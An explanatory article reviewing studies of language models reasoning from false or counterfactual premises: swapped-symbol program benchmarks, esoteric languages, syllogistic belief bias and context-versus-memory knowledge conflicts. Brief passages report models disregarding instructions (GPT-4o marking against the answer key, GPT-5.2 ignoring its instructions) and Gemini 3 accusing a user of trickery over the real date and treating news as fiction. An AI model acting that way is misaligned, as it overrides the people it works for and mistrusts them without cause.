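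Scores can depend heavily on how the prompt presents the rules, though. A second notation, K, covers the same language in fewer, larger steps. With K, QwQ's score on swapped symbols rose from 7% to 71%, so it can override the usual meanings fairly often. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 63% to 41%, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same in both notations. The gap between default and counterfactual scores in a single prompt format can therefore give a badly misleading picture of what a particular model can do.

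### Why a familiar symbol is the harder one

In the table, every reasoning model did better with invented symbols than with swapped ones, even though the invented version changes more of the program, including its keywords. A model has to look up the meaning of an unknown character in the rules, but it can always fall back on the usual meaning of a minus sign, just as it can fall back on base 10.

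Models may split the rare characters used as invented symbols into several tokens each, which makes the prompt longer and possibly harder to process. To test whether this was lowering GPT-4o-mini's scores, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave it new symbols that each took up a single token. Its scores fell slightly, so the splitting did not explain its difficulty with invented symbols.

Asking for a chain of thought raised the four ordinary models' scores by 36 to 52 points with usual symbols and by 14 to 36 points with invented symbols, but lowered all four scores by one to three points with swapped symbols. This would make sense if the models were running the program as ordinary C. Writing down each step helps a model keep track of the variables, which is where direct answers tend to go wrong, but it doesn't change how the model interprets a minus sign. In the program above, the model would write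 that x is 7 − 2 = 5, then that 5 is greater than 4, then that y is 1. Each step is correct in ordinary C, and the later steps build on the 5.

As with base 7, training a model to reason at length doesn't always solve the problem. The three DeepSeek models produce long chains of thought by default, yet scored 2% or 3% on the swapped programs. Something other than long reasoning separates them from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it is size, the kind of training or a habit of going back to the prompt.

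A second task in PLSemanticsBench gives some support to the last possibility. The model had to list, by number and in order, the rules needed to run a short piece of code. The researchers chose code that leaves the variables unchanged until the last step, so the model had little to keep track of. Swapping the symbols lowered accuracy much less on this task. Under small-step rules, QwQ fell only from 49% to 44%, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than before. Larger drops occurred under K, where o3-mini fell from 93% to 65%, and Thimmaiah and colleagues take the results as further evidence that models keep using the symbols' usual meanings. But QwQ's 5-point drop is far smaller than its 91-point drop on final values, probably because a model has to consult the list of rules to give a rule's number but can produce a value without it.

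The hardest task was to write out a program's entire run, with every rule used and the value of every variable after each step. Seven of the 11 models never managed it, even with the usual symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 32% under the usual small-step rules and 35% under the swapped ones. One missing step makes the whole answer wrong, so the task mostly measures how well a model keeps track of steps. The results also show that a model can get the final values right far more often than it can write out every step correctly.

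### How small lapses add up

Slips add up over the steps of a program as they do over the columns of a long sum. If a model slips back to the usual meaning in 1 step of 100, independently each time, its chance of getting through $n$ steps without a slip is

$$(1 - 0.01)^n.$$

The chance of completing a run without a slip is then 82% for 20 steps and 16% for 180. To complete 180 steps without a slip nine times out of ten, the model would have to average no more than about one slip in 1,700 steps. These lengths are typical of PLSemanticsBench, where the human-written programs take a median of 20 steps to run and a second set, which a language model translated from programming-contest solutions, takes a median of 180.

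A third set comes from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, normally to find bugs in compilers. These programs take hardly more steps to run, at 190, but they are much longer, with a median of 794 lines, against 106 for the translated programs and 19 for the human-written ones. Their if-statements are nested seven deep. The researchers tested their three best models on these larger sets. The table gives scores under small-step rules with usual, swapped and invented symbols, in that order.

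| Model | Human-written | Translated | Fuzzer-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 87 / 93 | 69 / 39 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 79 / 99 | 95 / 65 / 90 | 55 / 17 / 23 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 7 / 86 | 82 / 4 / 63 | 15 / 0 / 1 |

Swapping had seemed to barely affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lowered the model's score by 30 percentage points on the fuzzer-generated programs. Under the K rules, the score fell 43 points, from 69% to 26%.

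Independent errors accumulating over more steps would roughly explain Gemini's scores but not GPT-5-mini's. Gemini scored 98% on the short swapped programs, so if its errors were independent, it should have scored about 83% on programs nine times as long. It scored 87%. By the same calculation, GPT-5-mini's 79% on the short programs should have fallen to 12% on the long ones, but it scored 65%. GPT-5-mini probably misreads the symbols throughout some programs and reads them correctly throughout others, in which case extra steps add little risk. The calculation is rough because the lengths are medians and many steps don't involve a swapped symbol.

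Gemini dropped from 94% on the translated programs to 69% on the fuzzer-generated ones, even with the usual symbols. Compounding can't explain this drop, because the runs are about as long in both sets. Among the fuzzer-generated programs, the researchers' regression linked failure most strongly to longer runs and more variable assignments, so tracking the program's state is clearly part of the trouble. The size of the programs probably matters too, since the model has to find its place in hundreds of lines of meaningless code.

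Contradiction accounts for only part of Gemini's 30-point loss. On the same programs, its score fell 22 points with invented symbols, which contradict nothing. Under small-step rules, then, most of the loss seems to come from having to consult unfamiliar rules while running a huge program, and a smaller part from the symbols' old meanings. Under K, its score fell 20 points with invented symbols and 43 with swapped ones, so there the old meanings seem to account for about half the loss.

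### When the answer is short

A model that fails on a long program run or a long answer may have failed to follow the rules or merely lost its place. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrEx, a test that requires only a short answer. The model reads the rules and a program and decides whether the program will run or stop with an error. If it will stop, the model also gives the number of the rule responsible. The researchers took 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and putting the loop command "break" or "continue" outside a loop.

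The tests used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters from three families. On human-written programs under small-step rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 98% with the usual symbols, 71% with swapped ones and 88% with invented ones. On fuzzer-generated programs, it scored 90%, 57% and 57%. Random guessing would get about 17%. Shortening the answer therefore didn't remove the effect, but swapping symbols in human-written programs lowered the model's score by 27 points, compared with 92 points when it had to give final values.

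In PrEx, swapping symbols lowered accuracy on human-written programs by a median of 19 points across all the models, while inventing symbols lowered it by 32. This seems to contradict the finding that swapped symbols are harder than invented ones, but the two changes did not affect the faults equally. Swapping leaves "break", "continue", the remainder sign and variable declarations as they were, so only division by zero directly involves a symbol with a new meaning. Invented symbols replace all the operators and keywords.

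Division by zero accounts for a sixth of the programs, so a model that missed every case and made no other new mistakes would lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points. Marinov and colleagues report that swapping made models worse at spotting division by zero. With the swapped rules, the faulty line is "3045 * 0", which looks like a harmless multiplication. Two of the three strongest models, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and Ministral 3 14B, still lost more from swapping than from invented symbols, even though swapping affected so little of the test. Much of the higher median loss for invented symbols comes from weaker models and from models answering without a chain of thought, which often couldn't use the unfamiliar symbols.

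Some of the errors are due to strict marking. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder by zero but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23. The strongest models' most common mistake on human-written programs, saying that a faulty program would run, was more serious.

### Languages that are strange but contradict nothing

Esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, separate unfamiliarity from contradiction more completely. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Programs in Shakespeare look like plays. Some of these languages reuse familiar characters, but the model only has to work in a language it has rarely seen, without having to assume that Python has changed.

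*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. The prompt included full documentation for the language. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11%, and no model solved any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one point on average.

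These failures differed from those with swapped symbols. In Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda, between 70% and 100% of the programs written by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, broke the language's grammar and never started. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid, most were valid but often did the wrong thing, such as ending up one memory cell away from the right one. Reading a swapped minus sign as subtraction produces a plausible number, so that error is harder to notice than a program that won't start.

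Later scores were much higher. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave newer and existing models a workspace where they could edit files and run code without limit, and allowed three submissions per problem. The study left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. Across the other four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%. Both solved every problem in Whitespace.

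The two models did this largely by avoiding writing the hardest languages directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, and corrected the Python when something went wrong. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed all the tests. Python let it name the memory cells and reuse working pieces, so it no longer had to keep everything in order while editing raw symbols.

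GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with one attempt and no tools, and 5 when it could see the results of running its code and revise up to five times. With unlimited runs, it solved 29 under a ban on generators and 79 when it could use them. Opus 4.6 solved 64 with generators and 27 under the ban.

Sharma and colleagues described the strategy in writing to a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its score on Brainfuck stayed at 12 out of 80. When they also gave it a small library of Python code for building generators, its score rose to 64. Claude Haiku 4.5, an even weaker model, scored only 7 with the same library.

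A model with tools could handle swapped operators more easily by writing a short script to exchange each plus for a minus, make the other five exchanges, and run the result as ordinary C. PLSemanticsBench tests the model itself as the interpreter, so its scores measure how well a model holds to a false premise without tools. The script would work because the premise is a complete and exact list of substitutions. A premise such as "cats are reptiles" comes with no such list, so the model has to work out its consequences in ordinary language.

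## Judging what follows when premises or conclusions are false

Someone who supposes that cats are reptiles still has to judge which conclusions follow from that. Logicians distinguish this judgment from whether the premises or conclusion are true. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An argument's conclusion can therefore be false even if the argument is valid, or true even if it is invalid.

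Most tests of this skill use syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion and relate three categories with words such as "all", "some" and "no". Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

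The whale argument is valid but unsound. If every mammal walked, whales would have to walk too. A reader who starts from the conclusion notices that whales don't walk and rejects the argument. The error is in the first premise, not in the step from premises to conclusion.

The rose argument is invalid, although all three of its sentences are true. Flowers and roses both need water, but that doesn't establish that roses are flowers. An argument of the same form makes the flaw obvious: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. A reader who starts from the conclusion agrees that roses are flowers and never checks whether this follows from the premises.

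Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias, or a content effect. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard documented it in people in 1983, and Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported it in language models in 2022. Wu and colleagues included a logic task with false premises among their eleven tasks.

### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues reported tests of 14 models. They started from 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with the premises in the opposite order, one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and one with both changes. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it didn't. Logic and intuition agree in 82 of the resulting 160 items and conflict in the other 78, as they do in the examples about whales and roses.

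On average, the models scored 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and intuition agreed. The gap was only 0.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but 28 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking. All three can reason at length before answering, so it is odd that one is so much more biased than the others.

The make-up of the test offers an explanation. Of the 78 conflicting items, 58 are valid, compared with only 18 of the 82 agreeing ones, largely because nonsense conclusions count as unbelievable. A model that tends to answer "incorrect" whatever the argument is about will therefore do badly on the conflicting items. Suppose that a model accepts a share $r$ of valid arguments and rejects a share $s$ of invalid ones, regardless of their content. Its gap will be

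$$\frac{18r + 64s}{82} - \frac{58r + 20s}{78} \approx 0.52\,(s - r).$$

Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected nearly all the invalid arguments but accepted only 43% of the valid ones. By this formula, these rates alone would produce a gap of about 30 points. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree (%) | Accuracy when they conflict (%) | Gap (points) | Gap expected from a lean towards one answer |
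|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | −24.6 |

Across the 14 models, a tendency to favor one answer would account for about 7 of the 10.8 points. That leaves roughly 4 points for belief bias, which shows most clearly in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Gemma 3 seems to have the opposite of belief bias only because it accepts too many arguments of every kind. Given that tendency, it should have scored even higher on the conflicting items than it did.

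Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B avoid belief bias in the sense that they make almost no mistakes. Qwen3-Next Thinking instead judges too many arguments incorrect, and its scores don't show whether it also has belief bias. The cause of this tendency is unclear. Alibaba's reasoning models don't seem to share it in general, since Qwen3-32B accepted 99% of 5,000 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions in a Japanese test.

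Asking for step-by-step thinking made no significant difference for the 14 models, but the prompt also told them to respond with exactly one word, so models without built-in reasoning had nowhere to write the steps.

### A contest to remove the bias

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to this problem. Teams had to build systems that judge syllogisms by their form alone. In one item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the right answer is "invalid". The first subtask used 191 arguments in English, and others added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

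At least nine teams got every English argument right. One successful approach was to have a program judge validity instead of the language model. A standard syllogism can take only 256 forms, of which 24 are valid, so a program can look up the answer once it knows the form. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash replace the categories with letters and rewrite each sentence in a standard pattern such as "All B are A". A short program then checked the result against a table of valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also reached a perfect score by looking up forms.

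Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small neural network specifically to judge validity. They generated more than 23,000 English syllogisms with sensible, absurd or gibberish categories. The network scored 100% in English without special measures against bias. Across 12 languages, it scored 91% after ordinary training on the generated examples. Adding a penalty for treating believable and unbelievable arguments differently raised this to 99%, and adding examples in which relying on shared words leads to errors raised it to 100%. This shows that training can separate validity from believability, at least when there are only 256 forms to learn. Accuracy was 89% when the task combined several languages with irrelevant premises.

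These methods had little room to improve on the strongest models. Gemini 3 Flash, judging the arguments unaided, got 98.4% right in English and 96.9% across the 12 languages. The contest's scoring made such small differences look dramatic:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}.$$

A single mistake in the 191 English arguments cut a team's score from 100 to about 58. Even an unbiased system will make a few more mistakes in one group of arguments than another by chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) simulated unbiased systems in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* and found that only four entries in the English subtask had a content effect larger than chance would explain.

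The content effect in this formula has the same weakness as the gap in the 14-model comparison. It averages two differences in accuracy, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones, so favouring one answer raises it. In an extreme case, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, had language models translate arguments into formulas for a logic solver, a program that doesn't use the meaning of the words. The solver alone had a content effect of 26, mostly because faulty translations made it reject about half the valid arguments. They got better results when five combinations of model and prompt voted and the solver was used only for three-to-two votes. This raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

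GPT-OSS-20B was nearly perfect in the 14-model comparison but did so poorly in Akinfaderin and Diallo's preliminary tests that they left it out of the vote. When their program couldn't interpret a reply, it recorded the answer as "invalid", which may partly explain the poor results. Whatever the cause, a model's apparent bias can depend a great deal on how researchers collect its answers.

Some of the remaining errors are not clearly errors. Muhamad and colleagues give this example of Gemini 3 Flash falling for a believable conclusion: no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, therefore some vehicles are bikes. The argument is marked "invalid" in the answer key. But the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion if any bikes exist, and the organisers had confirmed to Kartáč and colleagues that every category should be assumed to have members. Kartáč and colleagues explain that the conclusion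 of a similarly structured argument about birds follows logically, but that the argument breaks the rules for a proper syllogism because one category appears in all three sentences. They considered only six of the 31 mistakes they examined in their own system to be clear errors. The others came from wrong answers in the key, arguments like the one about birds, and wordings such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant", which could mean either that no flowers are plants or that some aren't.

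### Does it follow, or is it true?

A model could fail these tests without being bad at logic. In conversation, "Is this argument correct?" is often a question about the facts, and a person who says no to the whale argument may just mean that whales don't walk. Clearer wording should help if models read the question this way, but it shouldn't help much if they can't work out what follows from the premises.

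The best evidence comes from *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 5,000 Japanese arguments on which Qwen3-32B did so well. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about a fifth of them. The researchers retested GPT-4o on 100 of these failures with five wordings. Repeating the original question corrected 5, casually asking whether the conclusion matched the premises corrected 3, and telling the model to think step by step corrected 87.

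Another wording warned GPT-4o that the argument might conflict with belief and told it to consider only the logical link and answer only yes or no. This wording corrected 76. Since GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model and the prompt left it no room to write out its reasoning, the result suggests that it could often identify what followed but had been judging something else.

Two things weaken this interpretation. A more polite version of the original question corrected 65 of the failures, even though it didn't make the task clearer. Every argument in the collection is also valid, so anything that made GPT-4o more likely to say yes would have raised its score. To show that a prompt separates the two questions, researchers would also need to try it on invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as the one about roses.

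The same limitation applies to the main results. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of the arguments, while Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, accepted 7%. A score so far below 50% can't come from guessing, but it could reflect either belief bias or a general tendency to answer no. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% at its normal reasoning effort and 69.2% at the lowest, so some models' scores do depend on how much they reason before answering.

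In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on arguments about what is obligatory and what is permitted. For example, if it is not obligatory to care for your children, it follows that you may leave them uncared for. GPT-4o judged 94% of such arguments correctly when their content agreed with common sense, 87% when it was nonsense and 72% when it contradicted common sense. Accuracy fell 7 points from common sense to nonsense and another 15 from nonsense to contradiction, so most of the loss seems to come from conflict with common sense rather than from unfamiliarity. Showing GPT-4o one worked example of each argument pattern raised its accuracy on the full set from 84% to 97%, while asking it to reason step by step raised it by about a point.

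In one of its mistakes, GPT-4o answered that "You must take care of your health" does not imply "You can choose to take care of your health". The expected answer was that it does, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. GPT-4o's explanation was that "can choose" suggests being free not to, which is how most English speakers would read it. The disagreement is about what the sentence means, so better logical reasoning wouldn't resolve it.

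Small models do seem to have trouble with logic itself. Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, to translate arguments into logical notation, and a theorem prover to judge them. This combination was right 96% of the time. When Qwen3 4B judged the arguments directly in English, it was right 84% of the time. When it judged the translated formulas itself, it was right only 79% of the time, and its content effect rose from 15 to 20. If its main problem had been judging whether conclusions were true instead of whether they followed, the formulas should have helped. However, the formulas still contained some of the content, in names such as "electronicdevice".

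Training a model on arguments without familiar words can also teach it to judge validity separately from plausibility. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96% accuracy. Such training may be necessary because of how models store validity and plausibility, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines.

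### Reasoning from an assumption in order to refute it

Mathematicians regularly reason from statements they believe to be false. In a proof by contradiction, they assume the opposite of what they want to prove and show that it leads to an impossibility. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, suppose that it is, and write it in lowest terms as $p/q$. Then

$$p^2 = 2q^2,$$

so $p$ must be even, and we can write it as $2r$. Substituting this gives $q^2 = 2r^2$, so $q$ must be even as well. But a fraction in lowest terms can't have two even numbers, so the assumption was false.

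The logic solver in Akinfaderin and Diallo's system checks syllogisms the same way. For the whale argument, it would assume that all mammals walk, that whales are mammals and that some whale does not walk. These three statements can't all be true, so the conclusion follows from the premises.

A language model that writes a long proof of this kind has drawn correct consequences, over many steps, from an assumption it means to reject. That is good evidence against the idea that models can reason only from what they take to be true. It is weaker evidence about how they handle suppositions such as "Paris is in Italy", because the two tasks treat existing knowledge in opposite ways. In the proof, every established theorem remains available, and a contradiction between the assumption and one of them completes the proof. "Paris is in Italy" immediately contradicts the known fact that Paris is in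 France. A mathematician would stop there and declare the assumption refuted, but someone answering the question about the Eiffel Tower has to set that fact aside and continue.

Keeping both claims would let a model conclude anything, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. For example, "Paris is only in Italy" and "Paris is only in France" together imply that the Eiffel Tower is on the Moon. Akinfaderin and Diallo guard against this by having the solver first check whether the premises contradict each other, and ignoring its result if they do. Such a check can't determine which of its many beliefs about Paris a model should give up, and a proof by contradiction never requires that choice.

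## When the text in front of a model contradicts a fact it has stored

A prompt that begins "If Paris were in Italy" signals a supposition, but most text that contradicts a model's stored facts comes with no such signal. A chatbot searching the web may find a page with an outdated figure, or a user may paste in a report that contains a mistake or describes something that happened after the model's training ended. The model then has a knowledge conflict and no instructions about whether to rely on the text or on its stored facts.

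Researchers typically study this conflict by recording a model's answer to a question, writing a passage that supports a different answer, and asking the question again with the passage in the prompt.

### Two studies that seemed to disagree

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), the first large study of this kind, found that models often ignored the passage they were given. The study replaced the answers in real passages with other names. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

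The main model was T5, an older Google model that the researchers trained to answer questions from a passage. They kept only the questions that it got right with the original text, then calculated what they called the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that match the original text and $p_s$ the share that match the altered one. Answers that match neither are left out.

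The ratio was about 30% on questions from T5's training data but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear there. Much of the model's tendency to favour stored answers over the passage therefore came from answers it had seen in training. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Adding altered passages to the training data brought the ratio below 3%.

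Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite with eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each model to answer questions and give background supporting each answer. If a model changed its answer when shown that background as evidence, they dropped the question, since the original answer was evidently not firm. For each remaining question, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer, and used a separate model to check that the passage supported that answer.

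When the prompt contained two passages that contradicted the model's stored answer and none that supported it, the memorization ratio on questions about people, places and creative works was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

The quality of the passages explains most of the disagreement. When Xie and colleagues swapped names instead, the same models that had followed the newly written passages mostly kept their stored answers. One altered sentence read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT answered that the capital was Washington. The rest of the sentence still pointed to the original answer. The newly written passages contain no such clues. One makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace, museums and a government website as evidence.

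Detail seems to matter as well as consistency. Given one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 57% of the time. This fell to 19% when the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to a bare statement of its answer. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

Given one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 chose the stored answer 65% of the time. It still did so half the time when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label is a little harsh, because keeping one's earlier opinion is reasonable when the evidence is evenly balanced. The effect of passage order is harder to defend. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, had a memorization ratio of 33% when the supporting passage came first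 and 83% when it came second, though GPT-4's ratio barely changed.

When a model changed its answer, it was sometimes accepting a correction rather than being fooled. ChatGPT's initial answers to these questions were wrong about as often as they were right, and when an answer was wrong, the researchers used the true one for the opposing passage.

### Famous facts and earlier answers

Newer models also follow a contradicting text by default, but less often if they have already given an answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The contradicting text was a single false sentence, such as one saying that *Breaking Bad* was directed by John Farrow, a film-maker who died decades before the series began.

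In one condition, the false sentence came directly before the question. In another, it came in the next message, after the model had answered. The questions fell into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects |
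|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

Jeripity Venkata measured the effect of fame with logistic regression, a method that relates a quantity to the odds of an outcome. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a model that follows the text 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. If $p$ is the probability of following the text and $v$ the number of monthly page views, the regression for GPT-5.5 has the form

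$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - 0.38\,\ln(v+1),$$

where $a$ is a constant. Each extra unit of log popularity, meaning about 2.7 times as many page views, multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.38}$, or about 0.68. Odds of 9 to 1 would become about 6 to 1, which lowers the probability from 90% to 86%. A subject with 100 times as many views is 4.6 units higher, and the probability would fall to 61%. The coefficients for the five models range from −0.38 to −0.50, though the evidence for Gemini is weak.

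Page views may partly reflect whether a model knew the answer at all. Without any contradicting text, Claude got only 52% of the questions right. A wrong answer about an obscure film is probably a guess, and the regression doesn't separate dropping a guess from giving up something the model knew.

The comparison between the first two columns is also flawed, because the words "New source disagrees" came before the false sentence in the second condition. That warning, rather than the model's earlier answer, may have made it more cautious. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the prompt left out the warning and only reminded it of its earlier answer in the same message. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the form of the conversation, but the wording changed too. The study also has only one author and did not vary the quality of the passages.

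### When the instructions name a source

These defaults matter less when the prompt specifies which source to use. On 100 of the same questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document. Whenever they gave either the true answer or the document's false one, they gave the false one. When they were told instead to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude and GPT-5.5 each gave the false answer to 5 questions, Gemini to 6, Llama to 41 and DeepSeek to 63. Gemini had almost always followed the document in the earlier test, so it evidently could disregard the text but didn't by default.

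As with the Paris question, a model could obey the document just by copying its answer. The instruction to ignore the document was also fairly easy to follow, because the false names were picked at random from answers to the same type of question. For example, one document named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

Sun and colleagues ran a harder test, using questions on which published sources disagree. For example, one source gives fishing as the main occupation in the village of Kodimunai, while another mentions medicine, engineering and trade. They identified which answer each model had stored and used the source with the other answer as a plausible contradiction. They had GPT-4o rewrite the passages to create implausible contradictions. The models chose among four answers.

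The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own beliefs, it chose its stored answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. The last figure is not far above the 25% expected from random choice. The plausible passages were not necessarily false, so GPT-5.2 may sometimes have reached a better answer by relying on them, but it was still disobeying the prompt.

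GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it knew. This result bears most directly on false premises, because someone asked to reason from an absurd statement should use it however absurd it is. GPT-5.2 was less likely to use a passage when it was implausible.

Models keep stored facts they should set aside and also adopt claims they should ignore, so making them generally more or less deferential to the text would fix one problem and worsen the other. Sun and colleagues saw this when they added explanations to the plausible passages. The score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rose from 70% to 86% when it was told to use only the passage, but fell from 26% to 4% when it was told to use only its own knowledge.

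Firmer instructions didn't help much either. Given a passage with a plausible contradiction, Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 19% when it was told to "try to" answer from its own knowledge and 23% when it was told that it must do so "strictly and exclusively". But contradictions made little difference to any of the models when the task was to copy a relevant sentence from the passage.

GPT-5.5 ignored false sentences, while GPT-5.2 failed to ignore plausible passages. This may reflect differences in the tests as well as the models. GPT-5.5 is a later model, but it also received single sentences, some of them absurd, with a warning about errors. GPT-5.2 received longer passages from real sources, without that warning.

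Stored facts can also interfere when a model marks other models' answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the answer key was "yes". The answer to be marked also said yes, but it repeated the passage's recommendation of sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the researchers had told it to accept the key and not to check facts. This is a sensible reaction to medical advice, but it was a mistake here because the task was to compare the answer with the key.

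### A model that didn't accept the date

Models also sometimes reject text that is true. In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information.

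The problem continued after the release. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives an example from a user who asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to Google's summary of its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, and then edited it. This may do no harm when the task is to improve the prose, but a model that treats the news as fictional could give bad advice about how to respond to it.

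These accounts of individual conversations can't show how often the problem occurs. Still, rejecting a date because it is later than anything in the training data is a particularly bad mistake, since people almost always use a model after that data ends. Gemini 3's stored knowledge was good evidence of when its training data ended, but not of when Karpathy was writing.

Other facts that change over time may cause similar trouble. Augenstein describes experiments, published in 2024, that compared facts that never change with facts that change or are disputed. Passages were less likely to change a model's answers about the second group, which are the facts most likely to need updating. Augenstein also cautions that tests with artificial passages exaggerate how often models reject what they read, because contradictions are uncommon in the documents that real searches find.

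### When a model should resist

If a text is meant as a report rather than a supposition, whether to believe it depends on how reliable the two sources are. Suppose that a model is right about a type of question with probability $m$ and a source with probability $s$, that their errors are independent, and that they now give different answers, one of which is correct. The odds that the model is the one in the right are

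$$\frac{m(1-s)}{s(1-m)}.$$

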